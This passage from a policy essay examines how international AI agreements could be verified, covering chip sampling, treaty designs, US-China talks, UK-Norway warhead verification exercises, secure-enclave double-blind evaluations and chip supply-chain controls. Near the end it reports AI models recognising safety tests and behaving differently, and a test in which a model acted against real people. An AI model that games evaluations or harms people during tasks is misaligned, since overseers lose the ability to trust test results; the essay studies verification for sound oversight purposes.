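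The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only 80 per cent, they must check 369 chips instead of 295 to be equally confident. They also have to draw the sample after they arrive and stop anyone from moving chips until they finish, or the operator could replace any dummies in the sample before they are checked. The same method works for logs. If an operator has falsified 100 of 10,000 equally long entries, re-running 295 would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, provided re-running always exposes a false entry.

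Sampling from a list of declared chips cannot reveal chips that were left off it. Inspectors would have to look for those through manufacturers' sales records, intelligence and visits to undeclared sites. The IAEA's Additional Protocol exists for the same reason, to help inspectors detect undeclared nuclear material and activities.

### Inspection by the two powers or by an agency

The draft treaty with the 16-chip limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The draft puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council, which other states with significant power or influence over AI could later join. A technical body would coordinate inspections around the world, but a typical non-frontier state would have to accept inspectors without having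 a vote on the council.

MIRI argues that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. Speed matters in AI, where Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection methods to need constant revision because capabilities change every six to 24 months. The draft also starts with intrusive inspections that give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Inspectors could later visit less often if engineers develop tamper-resistant ways for chips to report their own use.

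In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) favours building an international agency gradually. National institutes would first test frontier models and then develop their network. Governments would agree on common safeguards at AI summits. The agency would next check whether companies had kept their published promises, and try out remote monitoring. It would not hold trial inspections of data centres until the fifth phase, when it would check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features in the chips.

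By late 2026 the first two phases were well under way, since several institutes had tested frontier models and the network had run three joint exercises. The inspections in the last phase had not begun. Belfield is encouraged by the example of the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the IAEA took decades to acquire its present powers, and frontier AI might change radically in that time.

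A bilateral agreement could be faster, but it might include no inspectors. Mayhew and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow relied entirely on their own satellites and other intelligence to check their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences. They did not accept inspections at each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty. That treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission could not settle the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should take concerns about violations to a confidential commission early, before public accusations harden their positions. Third-party inspectors could give the commission an account of the facts that neither government had written.

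Argentina and Brazil show that mutual and third-party inspections can work together. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries. If the United States and China accepted a similar arrangement, other countries would not have to rely on the word of either. The comparison is imperfect because Argentina and Brazil were moving towards cooperation and neither had nuclear weapons.

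Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation whose inspectors would follow up anomalies in power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse a powerful one. Reluctance to make such accusations has kept challenge inspections unused. But automatic triggers could overwhelm the inspectors. If each of 1,000 sites had a monitor that raised a false alarm only once in 1,000 days, there would still be about one false alarm a day. The organisation would probably have to ask the operator for an explanation first, and send a team only if the answer was unconvincing.

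### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but their public agreements do not yet include inspections. Earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Americans sent mainly technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards trade and politics. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

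The United States and China formalized their cooperation on AI in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements establishing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

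On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

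The leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

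None of these accounts mentions an outside inspector, and so far there is little for one to inspect. A promise to exchange testing methods sets no limit on anyone's AI, and neither power is likely to let foreigners into its military command centres to check that a human makes the decisions.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States and China should use the talks to share what they know about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without making either side's restraint depend on the other's. Red lines could follow once there was more trust. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former American official, who thinks the talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Only McGuire's approach would soon create commitments for inspectors to check. Sharing information seems more likely to keep both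 governments talking, and it could later help them define such commitments.

Outside experts might get an earlier opportunity through the incident channel. If an AI agent damaged computers in both countries, each government might suspect the other of releasing it on purpose. Engineers from Singapore or Switzerland could examine the records and report to both governments. They would need permission for only one investigation, which is much easier to grant than a permanent right to inspect.

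Non-frontier states can prepare by inspecting each other's data centres. A Norwegian team could visit a data centre in Singapore with 10,000 chips, 100 of which the operator had secretly replaced with dummies. If the team checked 295 chips at random, it should find at least one dummy in about 95 per cent of such trials. A much lower success rate would mean that its checks were missing dummies or its samples were not random.

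## Inspecting without learning secrets

A Norwegian team that counts chips in a Singapore data centre learns little that the owner needs to hide. Checking a claim about a model without learning secrets is harder, because the best evidence is often information the developer needs to keep secret. An inspector who reads a developer's training code to confirm what it does could later help a rival copy it.

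Nuclear inspectors face a stricter version of this problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, and bars those countries from seeking such help. A British official therefore cannot show a Norwegian inspector how a warhead works, even if the inspector is there to confirm that Britain has dismantled one.

Arms control experts have two main ways to inspect without learning secrets. Managed access lets inspectors into a secret site under agreed limits on what they may see. An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Britain and Norway spent years practising with both.

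### A mock bomb in Norway

The project began in 2007. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), it was the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to work together in this field. The participants were four Norwegian laboratories, Britain's defence ministry and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation specialising in verification, observed.

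To avoid giving away real secrets, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power with ten old bombs left. Britain played "Luvania", which had no bombs and had accepted an invitation to verify the dismantling of one of Torland's. The exercises took place in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, and the "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

In December 2008 the British inspectors made a familiarisation visit to learn the layout and timetable and to agree on what they could do. Both sides thought they had settled most questions, but when the inspectors returned in June 2009 for the monitoring visit, they still had to negotiate many details.

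The inspectors did not watch the dismantling, which took several days. At agreed points, the hosts presented the bomb's radioactive core in a closed container. The inspectors had to establish a chain of custody, meaning that the core in the final store was the one they had seen at the start and that nobody had removed it along the way.

The hosts took away phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector and escorted them everywhere. The hosts also covered sensitive objects and checked every page of the numbered notepads they had handed out. Outside the secure area, the inspectors had an office where they could use their own computers.

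Before the dismantling began, the inspectors swept the rooms for hidden radioactive material and sealed them. Glitter set in glue gave each seal a random pattern that the inspectors could photograph and compare later, like the scratches inside the IAEA's metal seals. Cameras covered only harmless views, such as doors that the hosts had promised not to use and ceilings.

The inspectors made the most sensitive measurement with an information barrier, a device that the two countries had designed together. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from a closed container, which differ from one radioactive material to another. The electronics compared these readings with the declared material and showed a green light if enough of it was present, or a red light if not. The device then deleted the readings. The inspectors used it four times and got a green light each time. They checked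 all the other containers with ordinary detectors to make sure nobody was taking radioactive material out.

By the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the declared object had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had revealed no secrets. But some seals had peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors could not seal covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantling, and a cover might have hidden a container for stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

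The most serious gap was at the start of the chain of custody. The green light showed that the container held the right material, but it didn't show that the object was a bomb. Torland could have put the material in a dummy and kept the real weapon, and the inspectors would have followed the dummy to the store. The two governments call this the initialisation problem. They concluded that states without nuclear weapons could help maintain a chain of custody, but that their role in solving the initialisation problem was unclear.

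### A less helpful host

The countries swapped roles for the next exercise, held in December 2010 in a low-security building on an Atomic Weapons Establishment site. Some of the Norwegian inspectors had previously carried out inspections for the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, the planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help.

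The hosts would not release plans of the building or explain how the bomb's container was made. Citing safety rules, they limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The inspectors thought they would have 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts counted all time in the building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of it. The inspectors achieved the formal aims of the visit but could not work out how someone might smuggle material out. They had much less confidence in their findings than the 2009 team had.

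The two exercises had different tasks, sites and people, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the host's attitude. Still, the host's helpfulness probably contributed a lot to the 2009 result. If the United States and China ever admit inspectors to their AI companies, the two governments are likely to behave more like the hosts of 2010.

Researchers at King's College London, who worked with the two governments on later exercises, distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. The 2009 teams became friendlier during the week, and they reported high confidence despite obvious weaknesses in the methods. Some of that confidence may have been trust, which would be a poor basis for checking a rival.

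### Why neither side could trust the equipment

A host has to worry that an inspector's detector contains a hidden recorder, as the UN's cameras in Iraq reportedly contained hidden antennas. If the host supplies the detector instead, the inspector has to worry that it will show green whatever is in the container. In 2009 the hosts supplied everything the inspectors used in the secure area, and nobody checked whether it was genuine.

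Checking the equipment in turn does not solve the problem. Whether the inspectors' examination or the hosts' security check comes first, the side that goes second can alter the detector. Harack and colleagues see the same difficulty with AI hardware, and suggest that both sides examine it together in a building they have jointly secured.

The 2010 exercise tried random selection. The hosts presented a batch of seals, and the inspectors chose one set to take away and break open and another to use. If a batch of 20 contains five rigged seals, inspectors who test five at random have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one. But this protects them only if nobody can swap the remaining seals afterwards, and in the exercise both sides lost sight of their seals before using them.

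The information barrier was better protected because both countries knew its design. They built it in modules from ordinary commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace a module, then take the old one away to examine it. After a measurement, only the module that had processed the secret readings had to stay behind. The engineers also wrote the software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to check.

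Even a device that works as intended can reveal too much if inspectors use it too often. The later version tests whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, because the exact ratio may be secret. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, every answer would halve the range of possible ratios, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. The parties therefore have to agree on the threshold and the number of tests. The UK-Norway Initiative similarly suggests that hosts collect requests of any kind before finally agreeing to any of them, because answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined.

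In 2012 the two countries tried the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2015) still described it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

### More countries join

Other states soon became involved. The United States and twelve states without nuclear weapons sent delegates to a workshop in London in December 2011. From 2013, students from countries including Egypt, Russia and South Africa took part in exercises in Norway. Sweden and the United States later joined Britain and Norway in a partnership that ran a larger exercise at a British air force base in 2017. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, brought in more than 25 countries. France and Germany held an exercise under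 it in Jülich, Germany, in 2019.

These projects have trained people and exposed bad ideas cheaply, but no nuclear power has dismantled a warhead under a treaty with inspections of this kind. In an earlier programme, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how to verify secret forms of weapons material, but it ended in 2002 without leading to inspections.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

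The AI counterpart of the information barrier is a computer that runs an agreed test on a secret model and releases only the result. Harack and colleagues propose putting such computers in a neutral data centre, on the territory of a third state or under an international institution. The state under inspection and the state checking it would both examine the building and its hardware, and then monitor them continuously. Normally, nothing could enter or leave without both states' consent.

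The developer would keep training and running models in its own data centre. Equipment there would send both sides fingerprints of the data, hashes like those a network tap produces. When the inspectors wanted to check a model, the developer would send an encrypted copy to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the copy matched the earlier fingerprint, run the test and delete the copy.

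Fingerprints would solve part of the initialisation problem. A detector cannot distinguish a bomb from a dummy containing the same material, but changing a single parameter of a model changes its fingerprint. If the developer's equipment recorded the fingerprint while the model was serving customers, the developer could not submit a less dangerous version for testing. The developer could still hide a second model in an undeclared building.

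The neutral site would rely on secure enclaves, which many recent chips support. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The enclave can also sign a report of exactly which software it is running, using a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives harmful answers to at most 1 per cent of a certain class of questions about biological weapons. The steps below combine Harack and colleagues' design with a procedure piloted in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

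1. **Sealing the model.** Equipment at the developer's data centre records the model's fingerprint. The inspectors must trust that equipment.
2. **Agreeing on the question.** The two sides settle on 1,000 questions, which the developer will not see, and a limit of ten harmful answers. The developer must trust the inspectors to choose questions that fit the claim.
3. **Checking the computer.** The operator of the neutral site starts an enclave. Each side compares the enclave's signed report with the software it expects. Both must trust the chip makers, because the most basic software in the chips is secret and a leaked key would allow someone to forge the report.
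4. **Loading the secrets.** The developer sends the encrypted model and the inspectors send the encrypted questions. The enclave compares the model with its recorded fingerprint.
5. **Reviewing the code.** Each side reads the other's programs. It may black out sensitive parts if the software confirms that they use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data outside. Both must trust that the list has no loophole.
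6. **Running the test.** Once both sides approve, the model answers the questions and a scoring program counts the harmful answers. Both must trust the scoring.
7. **Releasing the answer.** The enclave reports "yes" if it counted ten or fewer, and "no" otherwise. It then deletes everything and shuts down. Both must trust the operator not to have tampered with the machine.

### What the pilots have shown

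An early trial involved Anthropic, staff from the UK's institute and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the test used five entries from a biology dataset. The model and the dataset were already public, so the trial protected no real secrets, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

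The August 2026 pilot protected some secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions.

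The technical paper is more cautious. The model relied on Google software that the engineers could not fully replace with open code, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the data centre, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report. The pilot therefore offered good protection against the questions leaking accidentally into Google's training data but much less against deliberate cheating by Google, and a foreign government would need protection against both.

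In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and judged them, rather than receiving a yes-or-no answer. Human judging is easier to get right than automatic scoring, but it lets the evaluator see everything the model wrote.

Physical attacks are another danger. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 used in the pilot, were not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs access to the machine, so an enclave's security depends heavily on who controls the building.

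The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. But larger models will add technical difficulties. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips just to store it at one byte per parameter. The connections between the chips would need encryption too.

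### What a non-frontier state could supply

A neutral state could host the data centre, under the kind of legal protection that inspectorates have in Vienna and The Hague. Using several sites in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. Security is the main obstacle. Harack and colleagues know of no public solution that would protect such a site against a determined attack by a capable state.

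The host could also provide the operators. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special privileges. A Swiss operator could therefore interrupt a test but not read the model or the questions, provided the physical protection held. Each side might also want the right to wipe the machines if it suspected an attack.

Checking the equipment may be the best role for a small state, because it requires good engineers but no frontier laboratory. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from its public source code and should get an identical copy. If the two copies' fingerprints differ, someone has changed the software. A single honest team can expose the change by publishing the mismatch, so engineers in Norway, Kenya and Singapore could each do the work independently. In the pilot, however, outsiders could read the source code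 of the enclave's operating system but could not reproduce the individual builds.

The same idea works for network taps at the developer's data centre, like those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Harack and colleagues suggest installing several independently designed devices that record the same traffic, one from each rival and one from a credible third party. If the devices' fingerprints of that traffic differed, all parties would receive an alert.

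Such devices could use older, simpler chips, which engineers can examine under a microscope. No known method can fully inspect an advanced AI chip without destroying it, and examining one chip does not prove anything about another. This problem is harder for AI inspectors than it was for the designers of the British and Norwegian barrier, who could choose simple parts for the whole device.

A non-frontier state could start with an exercise like the one in 2009. Norway could play the frontier developer, using an open-weight model in place of a secret one, while American and Chinese engineers played the inspectors. The organisers could secretly alter the model or rig a piece of equipment to see whether the inspectors noticed. They should also repeat the exercise with an unhelpful host.

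### When yes or no is not enough

Physicists agree on how to recognise the one radioactive material that the barrier in Norway had to detect, but evaluators have no equally settled way to recognise a dangerous answer from an AI model. Encrypting a poor test does not improve it, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the science of outside evaluation.

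Scoring errors are especially hard to correct when nobody can read the answers. Suppose the model in the example gives five harmful answers to the 1,000 questions, within the limit of ten. The scoring program catches four of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless answers, or about ten. It therefore counts about 14 and reports "no". The developer has kept its promise but cannot show that the program made a mistake unless someone looks at the transcripts. Both sides could reduce this risk by first testing the program on answers from a public model, where people can check every judgement.

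Unlike a warhead, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never showing signs of recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. A person reading that transcript would distrust the model's good behaviour, but an inspector who received only a "yes" from the enclave would not see the reason for doubt.

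Sealed tests are also unsuitable for some of the most worrying behaviour. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. The British institute's test of Mythos 5, in which the model acted against real people and organisations, depended on a live internet connection. A simulated internet inside the data centre would be safer, but the model might more easily detect that it was simulated.

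Harack and colleagues therefore consider letting people into the neutral site when automatic tests give an unclear result. An assessor would examine only the material that the developer had agreed to show, and could notice a scoring error or a model's remark about being tested. The inspecting government would learn only the assessor's single yes-or-no judgement. This arrangement has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

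An assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so the developer might demand that assessors not work for any government or leading AI company for some years after an inspection. In the most sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues imagine assessors living in isolation for years, though they think this would be unworkable in most situations. A neutral country could supply qualified people whom both sides accepted, but it would have to pay them well for the careers they gave up.

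## Using control over the chip supply chain

A sealed test can confirm that a model behaves as its developer claims, but it can't rule out a second model running on undeclared chips. The search for those chips can start with the companies that make chips and their parts, most of which are in states without a frontier developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Only a few factories can make the chips, while a developer may be able to spread a training run over many small sites.

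### Where the chokepoints are

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that others cannot soon replace them. Making an AI accelerator, a specialised chip such as Nvidia's H100, involves several. First, a lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the German company Zeiss supplies their mirrors. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Memory companies supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the dies. The last main step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts the dies and stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that conventional packaging cannot make these connections dense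 enough.

| Step | Where, and which companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML), with German mirrors | All |
| Advanced logic dies | Taiwan (TSMC) | 90 per cent of capacity |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC) | Nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Four-fifths of 2025 sales |
| Light-sensitive coating for wafers | Japan (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others) | Nine-tenths |
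| Machines that apply the coating | Japan (Tokyo Electron) | Nine-tenths |

The ASML entry follows Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of logic capacity at 85 to 95 per cent, counting its factory in Arizona. The Korean and Japanese shares are common industry estimates. Micron, the only other large maker of high-bandwidth memory, is American.

Some of these steps are much better than others for counting AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and laptops. A memory stack is therefore much stronger evidence than a logic wafer that someone is building an AI accelerator.

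### Who decides what a supplier may export

Formally, the supplier's own government licenses its exports. EU member states make their own licensing decisions, so ASML needs permission from the Dutch government rather than the EU. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands also restricted some older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Outsiders may find such policies hard to track. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that Dutch officials might start refusing certain licences by default without ever publishing that decision.

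In practice, the United States has considerable influence over other countries' chip exports. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. It used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and in December 2024 to restrict Korean sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

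The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by giving allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales are at risk. In early December the Dutch parliament sent Congress a letter of protest, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking European support, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

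Allied governments also face legal limits at home. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot act alone to control goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of 42 states, does not cover. It adds that joining a new regime for DUV machines would require legislation, which would be slow. But the Dutch restrictions of 2023 suggest that some national action is possible.

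American export rules can forbid a sale but cannot force a foreign company to sell. If South Korea ordered SK Hynix to stop supplying Nvidia, Washington would have to use other kinds of pressure. It has plenty, because Korean and Taiwanese factories depend on American tools and ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. A supplier state could refuse to sell, but its own factories might soon run short of parts if Washington retaliated.

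### Counting chips from sales records

Sales records could help a verifier estimate how many accelerators exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a global registry of each chipmaker's production volumes, technical specifications and sales, and of who holds the chips afterwards. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use sales records and spot checks by inspectors to check what owners declare. A developer would find these records hard to fake because they belong to other companies, many of them abroad.

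Suppose memory suppliers report selling 4,000,000 stacks and every accelerator uses eight, which is enough for 500,000 accelerators. Packaging sometimes fails and ruins the parts, so the verifier allows for losses of 5 per cent, which leaves 475,000. If owners declare 440,000, 35,000 remain unexplained. If each of those matched an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, they could reach the pledge's limit of 10²⁶ operations in 83 days.

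The result depends heavily on the loss rate:

| Losses | Accelerators expected | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 490,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 per cent | 480,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 per cent | 475,000 | 35,000 |
| 6 per cent | 470,000 | 30,000 |
| 8 per cent | 460,000 | 20,000 |
| 12 per cent | 440,000 | 0 |

Each percentage point in the reported loss rate changes the answer by 5,000 accelerators. A packaging company that lost 5 per cent but reported 12 could hide the entire original gap of 35,000. Outside estimates are too rough to expose this. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's shipments of its most advanced wafers in 2025 were 4 to 13 per cent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm. Errors of that size would amount to 20,000 to 65,000 accelerators in the example. A better check would be for TSMC to keep its failed packages until inspectors had counted a sample.

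Timing can cause an equally large error. Epoch AI assumes that memory enters packaging about eight weeks before the finished accelerator is sold. If suppliers sold the 4,000,000 stacks evenly over a year, about 615,000 would still be in production at year's end, enough for some 73,000 accelerators after losses. In a steady industry, a similar number carried over from the previous year would offset them. But if memory sales had just doubled, only half as many would have been carried over, leaving a shortfall of about 36,500 accelerators, which would explain the whole gap. Such growth is realistic, since sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

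The verifier also needs to know which accelerators the stacks went into. If a tenth of them went into models that use six stacks instead of eight, there should be almost 16,000 more accelerators than the simple calculation suggests. Records from a second step in the supply chain would help the verifier notice missing stacks. If Korean companies reported selling TSMC 4,000,000 stacks but TSMC had received only 3,800,000, the verifier would have to look for the other 200,000, enough for 25,000 accelerators.

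Sales records are much weaker evidence of where chips end up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's records could have listed the correct number of chips but the wrong buyers. Resale causes the same problem. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

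Companies would also have to share information they normally keep secret. In 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for supply-chain data during a global shortage, TSMC and the Korean memory makers left out confidential details about their customers. They might be more willing to tell a neutral auditor how many stacks each customer bought, but not at what price, if the auditor reported only totals and discrepancies.

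### Attaching conditions to a sale

A supplier state could also restrict sales to chips that report their location or record what they do. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A location report covers only the first of these, but it could reveal that someone had moved a chip out of a monitored data centre.

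The leading method for locating a chip measures how long it takes to answer a message from a server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within five milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key and answering from another machine.

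*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, describes the cost as feasible but not trivial, and warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. It favours timed messages, followed by physical inspections where results are suspicious, and recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers. A neutral state would be a better choice for an international agreement, because China would be unlikely to trust an operator certified by the United States.

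Congress may soon require some form of location check for chips. It is considering adding three chip-security bills to its annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

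*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be just periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that nobody has time to move the evidence. The requirement covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. This leaves a larger gap for verification, because most frontier training takes place in American data centres, and there would be no reporting requirement for chips that stay there.

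Taiwan and South Korea could close this gap. Taiwan could require location reports from every accelerator TSMC makes, and South Korea could allow memory sales only for accelerators that report their location. Nvidia would find it very hard to replace either country's suppliers. The two governments could also ask for a more ambitious feature described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a second processor in a tamper-proof case that monitors the AI chip and counts its operations. The count would help verify the pledge's limit directly. But Nvidia would have little reason to accept these conditions unless it believed the suppliers would otherwise refuse to sell.

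### A coalition that refuses supply

States that supply chips or their parts might persuade a government to accept verification by threatening to withhold them, although withholding them would not show what a developer is doing. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes the most ambitious plan of this kind, a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Members would try to stop anyone, including those two countries, from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans.

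The plan argues that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence, and that none can stop it alone. Without an agreement, they may have to ally with a leader and hope that it respects their independence after it wins. They would also rely on that leader to keep control of its AI, with little influence over whether it did. Nuclear rivals can deter each other indefinitely, but the plan predicts that a country that fully automated AI research would keep extending its lead until nobody could resist it.

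Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. A country that did dangerous research outside an agreed verification system would face stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, as if the research were an armed attack. They would agree in advance on what triggered each penalty and impose the penalties together, so that any retaliation would fall on all of them. The hope is that each superpower would eventually join to avoid being isolated while its rival was a member.

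The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together produce nearly a quarter of the world's output but have only about 8 per cent of its people. They would be about a billion people short, so they would need India or several countries the size of Indonesia to join. A coalition could also meet both conditions without any of the main chip suppliers, but its export controls would then have little force.

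### Leicht's objection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers can't steer frontier development, because a developer that finds foreign rules too burdensome can call on the American government for help, and no American government will let other countries dictate its AI policy. He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest in their plan about how much pressure would be necessary. But he thinks a group of politically different countries would never adopt the plan, because it offers no way to back down and gives each member a strong incentive to defect.

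Leicht also thinks that trying does harm. He expects governments short of money and influence to stop listening to advisers who want them to spend both on a global mission. He also expects Americans to see it as an attempt to regulate their economy from abroad, which would make safety measures less popular in the United States and international agreements harder to reach. He would rather have AI safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against misuse and protect their economies.

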